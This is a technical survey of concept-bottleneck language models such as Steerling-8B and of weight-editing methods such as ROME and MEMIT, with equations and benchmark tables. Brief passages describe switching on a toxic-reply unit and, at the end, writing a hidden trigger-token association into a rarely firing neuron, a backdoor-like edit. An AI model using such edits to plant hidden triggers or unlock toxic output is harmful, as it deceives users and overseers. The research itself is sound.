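Nobody seems to have published a later or larger codebook language model. Outside language, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, examined codebooks in an agent that learns to play the survival game Crafter. The codes were inconsistent, were not guaranteed to be unique, and did little to separate one concept from another. Game agents differ from language models, and this result does not refute the state-machine test, but it makes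 it risky to assume that codes will be clean where the true features are unknown, as they are in every language model trained on real text. Tamkin and colleagues tried only topics and left sentiment and style to future work. There are no codebook results on factual edits, gender bias or toxicity to compare with those of other methods.

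## Concept-bottleneck language models

Developers of concept bottleneck language models choose a list of concepts, such as "sports" or "tenant law", before training, and use labelled text to tie one unit of the model to each concept. An editor who wants the model to talk less about tenant law can then look up which unit to change. With a Backpack or a codebook model, the editor first has to find out which sense vector or code is responsible for the behaviour.

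Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design for classifiers in 2020. The first stage scores the input on a set of human-understandable concepts, and the second predicts the answer from a weighted sum of those scores. Training therefore needs labels for both the concepts and the answers, with one loss for each.

This design is hard to apply to text generation, because no list of concepts covers everything that affects the choice of the next word. In 2024 Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues gave generative models a second, unlabelled channel for the information that the concepts leave out. Ismail and others applied the idea to protein language models in 2025. These models predict amino acids instead of words, and their concepts can be properties of the protein.

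### What a concept's name leaves out

The simplest use of named units is in a classifier. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built one that sorts Yelp reviews into positive and negative. They used ChatGPT to generate 248 phrases that would mark a review as positive or negative, and a sentence-embedding model to score how closely each review matched each phrase. They then trained one unit per phrase to reproduce the scores, and a linear layer to classify reviews from the units. The classifier was right on 98.1% of test reviews, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary fine-tuned model.

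Then they switched off the unit for "overpriced". This changed the prediction for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive, and a separate language-inference model judged that 2,162 of them (79%) did complain about the price. The inference model may have missed complaints in the other 564, or the unit may respond to more than prices. The labelling method suggests the second explanation. After scoring, the researchers set each phrase's score to zero on every review of the opposite class, which raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average over four data sets. A positive review that complains about the price is therefore labelled as not overpriced, and the unit learns something closer to "overpriced, and the customer was unhappy".

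Concept leakage occurs when a unit carries information that its name does not cover. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" unit that also holds information about gender. Turning such a unit down still changes the output by the calculated amount, but an editor who reads only the label won't expect the pronouns to change along with the sports vocabulary.

### Keeping concepts out of the unlabelled channel

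For text generation, Sun and colleagues start from a finished Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters and rebuild its output stage. The model's last internal vector goes into two layers side by side. The concept layer has one unit per named concept, and its activations can't fall below zero. The other layer has no labels. A final linear layer reads both and produces the logits:

logits = W_c c + W_u u

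Here c contains the concept activations and u contains the unlabelled ones. A penalty on W_c pushes most of its entries towards zero, so each concept affects a limited set of words.

The next-token loss doesn't favour either channel. If u also encodes that a text is about sport, the final layer can predict "goal" and "season" from u without using the sports unit. That unit would still fire on sports articles, because it has its own loss, but changing it would have almost no effect on the output.

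To prevent this, the researchers train a small linear classifier that reads only u and predicts the concept. At the same time they train the unlabelled layer to make those predictions as even as possible, by minimising

L_e = sum over concepts of p log p

where p is the probability the classifier gives each concept. With four topics, a classifier that is certain produces a value of 0, and one that puts 25% on every topic produces log 0.25, or about −1.39, the lowest value possible. If this adversarial training succeeds, u holds nothing about the topic that a linear classifier can pick up. The final layer is linear too, so it has to get the topic from c. The researchers discard the classifier once training ends.

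They tested the design on four data sets and used the class labels as concepts: positive and negative for two sets of reviews, four news topics, and 14 categories of encyclopedia entry. To steer the model, they set the chosen unit to 100 and the others to 0, then had it write 100 tokens without a prompt. Steerability is the share of texts that a separate classifier assigned to the chosen class. Perplexity here measures how improbable the generated texts are under the original Llama model, so lower values mean more fluent text.

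| Data set | Concepts | Steerability, adversarial training | Steerability without it | Perplexity, adversarial training | Perplexity without it | Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 116.22 | 59.19 | 84.70 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 13.03 | 12.39 | 6.62 |
| AG News | 4 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 18.25 | 17.93 | 12.52 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 37.59 | 35.13 | 41.50 |

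The most active concept unit also matched the text's true label in 94.4% to 99.2% of cases, within one percentage point of a Llama model fine-tuned only for classification. Adversarial training had little effect on this accuracy. On AG News, accuracy was 94.2% without it and 94.4% with it, while steerability rose from 0.52 to 0.85. A unit can therefore detect its concept accurately and still have little effect on what the model writes, so high detection accuracy doesn't show that an edit will work.

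Sun and colleagues describe steerability without the adversarial step as close to random generation. That fits the 0.57 on film reviews, where chance is about 0.5 for two sentiments. Steerability was above chance for the four news topics (about 0.25) and the 14 categories (about 0.07), so the units there kept some influence. They also consider the perplexities similar to the ordinary model's, because garbled text can score around 500. This is fair for DBpedia but generous for Yelp, where perplexity is double the ordinary model's.

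Their steering test includes no competing method. It lists the ordinary Llama as having no steerability, although anyone could prompt it for sports news or fine-tune it on sports news. The edit is also blunt, because with one unit fixed at 100 and the rest at 0, the concept channel adds the same numbers to the logits at every step, regardless of the text so far. This can fill a text with a topic's vocabulary, which is what a topic classifier detects.

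For their toxicity test, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 into a chatbot with four units. Two detect whether the user's request is harmless or harmful, and the other two set whether the reply is benign or toxic. Detection was 99.96% accurate on the test set, and steerability was 0.91, so the reply followed the chosen setting about nine times in ten. Anyone with access to the model's internals can also switch on the unit for toxic replies. Neither score measures whether the chatbot's answers to harmless questions stayed as good as before.

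### How Steerling-8B splits its internal vector

Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs trained from scratch, has 33,732 named concepts, compared with at most 14 in Sun and colleagues' text-generation models. Guide Labs released the weights in February 2026 with a short announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), and Madsen and colleagues' technical report followed in June.

The training text was too large to label by hand, so Guide Labs built an automated pipeline. It extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into the concept list, and trained an annotator model to label more than a trillion tokens. Each label means that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk of text, which is about 150 tokens long for web pages.

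Steerling is a diffusion language model. It fills in a block of 64 blanks over many passes, starting with its most confident predictions, whereas most language models write one token after another. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a concept usually spans several words.

At each position the transformer produces a vector h. The concept module, which sits between the transformer and the output layer, rebuilds it as a sum:

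h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + kₙKₙ

K₁ is the embedding of the first named concept, a vector learned in training, and k₁ is its activation, a number between 0 and 1 that the module computes from h. The term û is a similar sum over 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which form during training without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains, h − k̂ − û. Because the output layer is linear, the logit of any token y splits in the same way:

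logit(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

W_y is the output layer's row for that token. A single concept i contributes kᵢ × (Kᵢ·W_y).

Suppose the concept for tenant law has an activation of 0.8 and its embedding gives the word "lease" a score of 5. The concept then adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the logit of "lease", and setting the activation to zero removes that 4. As with a Backpack sense, the concept changes the logits of the same words in the same proportions everywhere, and only its strength depends on the context. The editor must keep ε at its old value, because ε is the remainder and recomputing it after the edit would add the 4 back.

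An exact split is easy to get, because the three terms add up to h whatever the concepts are. An ordinary transformer's last vector could be split over any list of vectors in the same way, with a residual to make up the difference. The split's usefulness depends on how much the residual contributes and whether the named concepts do what their names suggest. In the finished base model, the named and unknown concepts together account for 87.6% of the contributions to the logits, measured by absolute value. That figure does not separate the named concepts from the unknown ones, and an editor has to interpret the unknown ones afterwards, as with the codes in a codebook model.

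An earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through concepts. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because a test model with about 1.5 billion parameters did clearly worse without it, scoring about 31% against 36% on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. Guide Labs report that removing the residual from the finished Steerling has only a small effect on several benchmarks.

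### Four losses and teacher forcing

Training minimises the sum of four losses, with equal weights:

- The language-modelling loss measures how well the model fills in the blanks from h̄.
- The concept loss compares the activations with the labels. Since a label covers a whole chunk, training first combines the activations over the chunk's masked tokens as 1 − (1 − k at the first token) × (1 − k at the second) and so on. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78, so one confident token is nearly enough.
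- The reconstruction loss trains û to match what is left of h after subtracting the embeddings of the correct named concepts. This shrinks the residual.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between k̂ and û, so that the unknown concepts do not duplicate the named ones. It does the job that the adversarial classifier does for Sun and colleagues.

These losses do not rule out leakage, because the language-modelling loss improves whenever a concept's activation carries information useful for prediction, even if that information doesn't fit the concept's name. Madsen and colleagues counter this with teacher forcing (a term that has a different meaning in tests of factual edits). For a share of the training steps, they replace the model's own activations with the correct labels, so the language-modelling loss cannot reshape those activations. They reduce this share from 100% to 50% by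 the middle of the main training run, and to zero during a shorter second stage, because no labels exist when people use the model.

A trial with the 1.5-billion-parameter model shows why the labels were not dropped sooner. Cutting their share to zero early did not change the model's general ability. But another language model also rated, out of 5, how well the words each concept promotes match the concept's name. That score stopped rising near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 when the share stayed at 50%. The finished base model scores 3.77.

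The overlap between named and unknown concepts was harder to control. The independence loss, which measures this overlap, stayed low for most of the main run, then rose steeply in the last third and ended at 1.91. The second stage reduced it to 1.55, but instruction tuning raised it to 2.86. Suppressing a named concept in the instruction-tuned model is therefore more likely to leave related information in the unknown concepts.

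### Steering towards a concept

Steerling's standard steering method works on the transformer's layers, ahead of the concept module. It begins with the concept's own embedding, scaled to length one:

e = K / |K|

For several concepts at once, the editor adds their embeddings before scaling. The next step sets the strength γ. One unit of e raises some token's logit more than any other's, and this largest effect differs between concepts, so Madsen and colleagues divide a fixed target τ by it:

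γ = τ / (largest value of e·W_y over all tokens y)

With a target of 10, a concept whose largest effect is 0.5 gets a strength of 20, and one whose largest effect is 2 gets a strength of 5. During generation, the system adds γe to the hidden state at every position that is still blank, in every layer from a chosen one onward. Activation steering in dense transformers also adds a direction to the hidden state, but researchers estimate that direction after training.

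Because later layers respond to the added vector, the exact logit formula no longer predicts the outcome, and injecting a concept can fail. At the end of the main training run, about a third of the concepts Madsen and colleagues tried never became active at any strength. They attribute this to the training, which had never exposed the model to an injected concept. They therefore added four short phases to the second stage, in which they injected concepts and trained the model with two further losses, one for activating the injected concept and one for producing words associated with it. Although the model had a named unit for every concept, those units could steer it reliably only after this separate training.

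To score steering, they had the model continue a fixed prompt for 128 tokens for each of 72 randomly chosen concepts. Another language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct, gave each text two grades from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the main run, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
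| After the main run, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After the main run, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After the second stage, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the prompted text read much better and scored higher overall. Madsen and colleagues give no prompting score for the later model, so it is unclear from these figures whether the extra training closed the gap. The harmonic means in the table are calculated from scores averaged over all the texts. When they are calculated text by text, so that a response without the concept gets zero, the later model's score drops to 0.963 out of 2.

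Only part of the improvement came from the steering exercises. In a trial run of 10 billion tokens, further training without the exercises raised the concept score to 1.208. With them, the concept score reached 1.244 and quality rose from 0.989 to 1.139. Benchmark scores barely changed.

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports the same trade-off between concept and fluency in a separate test. Across 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. These scores can't be compared directly with those in the table because the prompts and set-up differ.

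### Suppressing a concept

To push the model away from a concept, Madsen and colleagues make γ negative and also lower the logits of the concept's words directly. Simply subtracting s(e·W_y) from each token's logit, where s is the strength and e·W_y is the score the embedding gives the token, would lower the logits of words the concept favours. But it would also raise the logits of tokens with negative scores, and many scores are negative for no meaningful reason.

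Suppose the concept is academic publishing, s is 5, and its direction scores "journal" at 0.8 and "breakpoints" at −0.6. Plain subtraction takes 4 off the logit of "journal" and adds 3 to that of "breakpoints", which makes it about 20 times as likely relative to a word with a score of zero. In Madsen and colleagues' own example with such a concept, "problem" and "breakpoints" were among the unrelated words that rose. Their remedy is a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero:

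new logit(y) = logit(y) − s × ReLU(e·W_y)

"Journal" still loses 4, and "breakpoints" stays where it was.

This subtraction penalizes the same words at every position, even where the concept is inactive, because neither e nor W depends on the text. It would make "journal" rarer even in a story about someone's diary. Setting the concept's activation to zero inside the module removes only what the concept contributed, so it has no effect where the concept is inactive. Nguyen describes this method with a prompt about a landlord who won't return a deposit, which the model normally continues with advice on legal action and lawyers. The editor zeroes the unit for tenant-landlord law. This edit doesn't affect legal words that reach the output through û or ε.

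*Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports that the base model gave harmful responses to 80% of a set of prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation from the WildGuard data set. Two interventions together reduced the rate to 29%: suppressing the concepts that were active during harmful responses, and copying the concept activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the prompt. Guide Labs say this worked better than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples.

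That comparison is weak because the fine-tuned model was a LLaMA-8B, not Steerling. The company also doesn't name the judge that decided which responses were harmful. Copying the activations of a refusal is close to instructing the model to refuse, and every prompt in the test called for a refusal. In ordinary use, something would first have to decide which requests to override, and the post gives no figure for how often the intervention blocks harmless ones. Even with the intervention, nearly three harmful responses in ten remained. The test also measures whether a model helps with harmful requests, not whether it can continue an angry comment without slurs.

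Factual edits fit the design less well. Ismail and colleagues list "surgical knowledge edits" among its capabilities, but the examples they describe remove unwanted concepts. Madsen and colleagues say the library mostly describes what documents are about. Such a library may well include African geography, but it has no obvious unit for the fact that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya.

### What the concept module costs

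The concept module accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Most of these are in two tables for the named concepts, one to compute activations and one to hold embeddings. Each table has about 138 million parameters, in 33,732 rows of 4,096. For a fixed list of concepts, the tables grow in proportion to the model's width, while the transformer grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers times the square of the width. The module's share therefore falls as the model grows. It is 89% for a transformer of about 10 million parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to be below 1% at the size of the leading models. That holds only if the list stays the same length, but they hope to reach millions of concepts. A million named concepts in the same format would need about 8 billion parameters, as many as all of Steerling, unless the tables were compressed as they already are for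 the unknown concepts.

The loss of ability is harder to measure. Madsen and colleagues base their claim of a small, fixed drop on ordinary and diffusion models of many sizes, which they trained with and without the module. The small models distort the comparison because a library of this size is too large for them, which makes the gains at larger sizes look steeper. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that models with the module would eventually overtake those without it. The curves did predict Steerling's loss fairly well from runs with at most about 1/250 of its computing power. The predicted loss was 2.61, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

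The eight-billion-parameter models are compared with other groups' models, which have no concept module and also differ in data and design. The figures below are average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The two sets share four benchmarks.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
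| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | not listed |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

The six base models average 57.8. Steerling scores about 11% lower, in line with the company's claim of roughly 10%. It beats two of the six, both older models. LLaDA, a diffusion model like Steerling, used about twice the computing power and scored ten points more. Among the instruction-tuned versions, Steerling is about 26% below the average of the others, a much larger gap than the company's figure. Madsen and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in mathematics and coding to a training mix with little of either, and part of the loss in general knowledge to a schedule that blanked out too much of the text late in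 the main run, neither of which involves the concept module.

Guide Labs ran all of these tests on its own model. The weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the steering and suppression experiments and add the missing comparisons, such as prompting the finished model or fine-tuning Steerling itself to refuse.

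## ROME and MEMIT

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and its successor MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) edit a finished dense transformer, so they need none of the special training that Steerling, the Backpacks and the codebook models went through. They change a small part of its weights without changing its size or speed. Restoring the old weights undoes the edit.

ROME also takes little computation per edit. Meng and colleagues used it to change a fact in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, in about two seconds on one graphics card. Hypernetworks, which are separate networks trained to predict the weight change needed for a new fact, take about a tenth of a second per edit, but only after hours or days of training. ROME instead uses a formula, a sample of Wikipedia text and a short search for one vector. It does not require reducing the model's performance beforehand to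 make it editable, so the only damage comes from the edits themselves.

An editor does have to decide which weights to change. Meng and colleagues based that decision on an experiment they named causal tracing.

### Causal tracing

They collected 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, of the kind "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". Each statement goes through the model in three ways:

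1. In the clean run, the researchers record the hidden state (the running total in the residual stream) at every token and after every layer. On average, the model gave the right answer a probability of 27.0%.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "Space Needle", and let the model continue as usual. The probability of the right answer fell to 8.47%.
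3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but set one hidden state, at one token and one layer, back to its clean value. The later layers then work from that clean state and the noisy rest.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" to 8% and restoring one vector raises it to 17%, the effect is 9 percentage points. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer maps where the information needed for the answer passes through the network.

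The map had two strong areas. The top layers at the prompt's last token were an obvious one, since the model reads its prediction from there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, well before the model has to answer. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points lost to noise. (An appendix puts the restored probability at 15.0%, which would make the gain about 6.5 points.)

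A hidden state holds everything that earlier layers have added, so this result does not show which sublayers matter. Restoring the output of one MLP or attention sublayer did almost nothing, so the researchers restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. Ten layers are about a fifth of GPT-2 XL, so this localises the fact only to a broad band of layers.

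In another test, the researchers restored a clean hidden state at the last subject token but froze the MLPs there at their corrupted outputs. The restored states then lost their effect in the lowest layers but kept most of it in higher layers. Freezing attention in the same way made no such difference. These results fit the hypothesis that MLPs in the middle layers turn an encoded name into properties of the thing named, and that attention in later layers copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

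This pattern is an average, and individual prompts can differ from it. For "Windows Media Player", the deciding token was "Windows", not "Player", and the model's prediction of where Madame de Montesson died depended mainly on "Madame". GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX gave similar maps, although attention in their earliest layers mattered more.

To test their causal tracing results, Meng and colleagues made ROME edits at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they generalized to paraphrases best at layer 18, within the range of layers that tracing had identified. This supports their account of where facts are stored, although *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites later evidence that the traced location is not always the best one to edit.

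### An MLP as a memory

Tracing points to the MLPs, but an editor also needs to know how an MLP's weights hold a fact. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each neuron works like an entry in a lookup table. The key is the pattern that makes the neuron fire, and the value is the vector it adds. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 training texts that made each fire most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every neuron. One neuron fired on text ending in a time range, such as "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until".

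The values were harder to interpret. In the top layers, the word that a neuron's value favoured most matched the actual next word of the input that activated the neuron most up to 3.5% of the time. Chance would give 0.0004%, but in the lower layers the rate was close to zero. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. Changing one neuron is therefore unlikely to change one fact cleanly.

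ROME treats the whole layer as the memory instead. Let k be the list of firing strengths of all the neurons in an MLP, and let W be the matrix whose columns are the vectors that they add. The MLP's output is then

v = W k

which is the sum n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … in another notation. Here k as a whole is the key and v is the value. Any matrix can store many such pairs approximately, an idea from the 1970s that *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) had already used to edit image generators. To change a fact, the editor has to find the key for its subject, choose a new value, and alter W so that this key retrieves that value.

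### ROME's update

ROME computes the key by running texts that end with the subject's name through the model and recording how strongly the neurons fire at the name's last token. This varies with the words before the name, so ROME averages over 20 short random openings. Without the openings, the overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

A search by gradient descent finds the value. The search leaves the weights alone and adjusts a vector z that stands in for the MLP's output at the last subject token. It minimises

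L(z) = average of −log p(new object after the prompt) + change in predictions after "[subject] is a"

The first term makes the new answer probable after several random openings. The second, a KL divergence, penalizes changes in the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is. It doesn't always prevent them. After an edit that attributed the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, the model wrote in one sample that Microsoft had used it for years "as a standard for Microsoft Office".

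With the new key k₁ and value v₁ in hand, the last step changes W. Suppose that training left W as the best least-squares fit to the old keys K₀ and their values V₀. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

W C = V₀K₀ᵀ, where C = K₀K₀ᵀ

The edited matrix W′ should fit the old pairs as well as possible while satisfying W′k₁ = v₁ exactly. Adding that constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a vector Λ, changes the equation to

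W′ C = V₀K₀ᵀ + Λk₁ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ

and putting this into W′k₁ = v₁ gives

Λ = (v₁ − Wk₁) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The change to W is rank-one, meaning that it is one column multiplied by one row. The old keys K₀ and values V₀ are unknown, but V₀ has dropped out of the formula and K₀ appears only through C. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 firing vectors, taken at all kinds of tokens in random Wikipedia articles. C shows which directions are common in ordinary text, and C⁻¹ makes the edit rely less on them. Nobody trained W to be a least-squares memory, so the formula relies on an approximation that only tests can justify.

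### Where side effects come from

The same formula gives the effect on any other key k. Its output changes by

(v₁ − Wk₁) × (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The first factor is the full change the editor wanted for the subject, and the fraction is the share of that change that the other key receives.

A layer with only two neurons shows how this works. Let the first number in the output push towards "Paris" and the second towards "Rome". The key for the Eiffel Tower is (0.6, 0.8), the key for the Louvre is (1, 0), and

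W = [4 2; 0 0]

with a semicolon between the rows. Both keys retrieve (4, 0), so the layer places both buildings in Paris. The editor wants the Eiffel Tower to retrieve (0, 4), a change of (−4, 4).

If C is the identity matrix, it treats all directions alike. The Louvre's share is then the overlap of the two keys, 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, divided by the Eiffel Tower key's overlap with itself, which is 1. The Louvre's output moves by 0.6 × (−4, 4) = (−2.4, 2.4) and becomes (1.6, 2.4). The edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, as intended, but it also moves the layer's output for the Louvre towards Rome.

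Now suppose that ordinary text uses the first direction more, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k₁ is (0.15, 0.8), and the Louvre's share falls to 0.15 / 0.73, or about 0.21. Its output becomes roughly (3.2, 0.8), which still gives Paris. The Eiffel Tower's output still moves to (0, 4).

The protection depends on which directions are common. If the two diagonal entries were 1 and 4 instead, the Louvre's share would be 0.6 / 0.52, or about 1.15, so it would change more than the Eiffel Tower. C keeps the average error on sampled text low, but it does not protect a neighbour whose key lies in an uncommon direction. Real layers have thousands of neurons, which lets keys overlap less. Buildings in the same city are still likely to have similar keys, so an edit is most likely to affect neighbouring subjects.

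### Thousands of facts at once

An editor could apply ROME repeatedly, but C describes only the Wikipedia sample. Nothing in the formula protects the edits already made, so a later edit can overwrite an earlier one. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, solve for all the new facts together. Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys and those of V₁ the new values. MEMIT chooses the change Δ that makes the total squared error over old and new pairs as small as possible:

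(W + Δ)(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for the original W, as before, leaves

Δ = R K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

R contains the changes that the editor wants. The term K₁K₁ᵀ accounts for overlaps among the new keys, so the edit for the Louvre is adjusted for the edit for the Eiffel Tower. C₀ is the Wikipedia estimate multiplied by λ, typically 15,000, which sets how much weight the old knowledge gets. ROME has no such setting, because the scale of C cancels out of its formula.

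ROME requires the new key to retrieve the new value exactly, while MEMIT only reduces the error. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two as versions of one objective that differ in this constraint. For a single fact, MEMIT's formula makes q/(1 + q) of the desired change, where q = k₁ᵀC₀⁻¹k₁. The layer therefore makes 90% of the change if q is 9 and half if q is 1. Raising λ lowers q, which weakens the edit but better preserves the layer's other outputs. In the experiments, raising λ steadily improved scores for neighbouring facts and fluency but lowered efficacy and paraphrase scores. The combined score was highest at a λ of around 10,000.

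MEMIT also divides the work among several layers, on the reasoning that many small changes do less harm than one large one. Tracing picked out layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each fact, gradient descent finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. The researchers limit the change to three quarters of the length of the original state.
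2. Starting with layer 3, the formula changes the MLP so that it supplies one sixth of the difference between the current state and the target.
3. The model runs again, because the change to layer 3 has altered what later layers receive. Layer 4 then supplies one fifth of the remaining difference, layer 5 one quarter, and so on until layer 8 takes on whatever is left.

If every layer met its target and nothing else shifted, each would contribute a sixth of the total change. In practice, later layers make up for earlier shortfalls. Editing more layers improved efficacy and results on paraphrases and neighbouring facts. Edits to late MLPs or to attention sublayers did considerably worse.

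### The original results

The CounterFact scores below are the percentage of prompts on which the desired answer is more probable than the alternative. For neighbouring subjects, the desired answer is the true one. In the single-fact tests, the researchers evaluated each edit separately, on 7,500 facts for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. MEND is a hypernetwork.

| Model | Facts in the model | Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
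|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0 | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1 | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1 | MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-J | 0 | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | 1 | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-J | 1 | MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
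| GPT-J | 10,000 | Fine-tuning of one layer | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| GPT-NeoX | 0 | None | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | 10,000 | MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

A single ROME edit generalised to nearly all paraphrases and lowered scores on neighbouring subjects by only three or four points. No other editor in the comparison combined such broad generalisation with so small a loss. Edited models also wrote some text that fitted the new fact in ways the edit had not specified. For example, after an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL listed Loch Lomond among the island's surroundings.

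MEMIT's neighbouring-subject score on GPT-J is about ten points below that of the unedited model, so 10,000 edits affected nearby facts. The alternatives did much worse at this scale. ROME had begun to degrade at 32 successive edits, and after 10,000 its scores were near 50%, about chance level. Fine-tuning reached almost perfect efficacy, but its text became extremely repetitive, and the fluency score fell from 622.4 to 293.9, compared with 619.9 for MEMIT. However, the fine-tuning baseline changed only one layer, and the researchers chose not to tune more layers. With small batches of facts, ROME generalised to paraphrases better than MEMIT, probably because of its exact constraint.

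On zsRE, an answer counts as correct only if the model ranks it first. With GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 99.8% on the edited questions and 88.1% on paraphrases. A version of MEND trained on zsRE did better on paraphrases, at 99.3%. MEMIT inserted 10,000 real facts into GPT-J and scored 96.7% on the edited questions and 89.7% on paraphrases, up from about 26% on both. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. Ten thousand successive ROME edits lowered it to 0.9%, and the model then answered only 21.0% of the edited questions correctly.

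Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues also tried two more practical updates on GPT-J. They inserted the results of the US elections of November 2022, and the new answers became more likely than the old ones on every edited prompt and on 94% of paraphrases. They then taught the model which constellations 289 stars belong to, and its accuracy rose from 53% to 86%.

The 10,000-fact edit took 7.4 hours. Finding the target states one at a time took about 6.5 of those hours, and the researchers note that this step could run in parallel.

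### Later editors in the same family

Many newer methods still find a target vector and then solve for the weights, but they change the equation in the second step. Most were developed because repeated editing gradually erodes a model's other knowledge, as *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found with both ROME and MEMIT. EMMET, from 2024, applies ROME's exact constraint to many facts at once. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) and *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) describe editors from 2025 such as PRUNE, which limits how numerically unstable the model can become, and DeltaEdit, which keeps each new update at right angles to earlier ones.

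AlphaEdit, also from 2025, allows changes only in directions that the protected keys do not use, which would make their share of any edit zero. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) lists BetaEdit, EvoEdit and LOKI as 2026 methods that build on AlphaEdit. SimIE takes the output of a single-fact editor such as ROME and corrects it for previous edits. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) edits models with SimIE, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, then tries to undo the edits.

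The original methods are still in use. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) studies MEMIT as the representative method of its type. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compares versions of MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit over 10,000 successive zsRE edits. These versions ignore earlier edits, add the earlier keys to the protected set, or reproduce the result of making all the edits in one batch.

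*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes another variant, which avoids existing memories by writing a new association between two random tokens into the MLP neuron that fires least. The target token rose from rank 578 to rank 1 wherever the trigger token appeared. Elsewhere its rank barely changed, and prediction error on general text rose by only about a quarter of one percent. However, linking two tokens is much simpler than changing a fact about a named subject.

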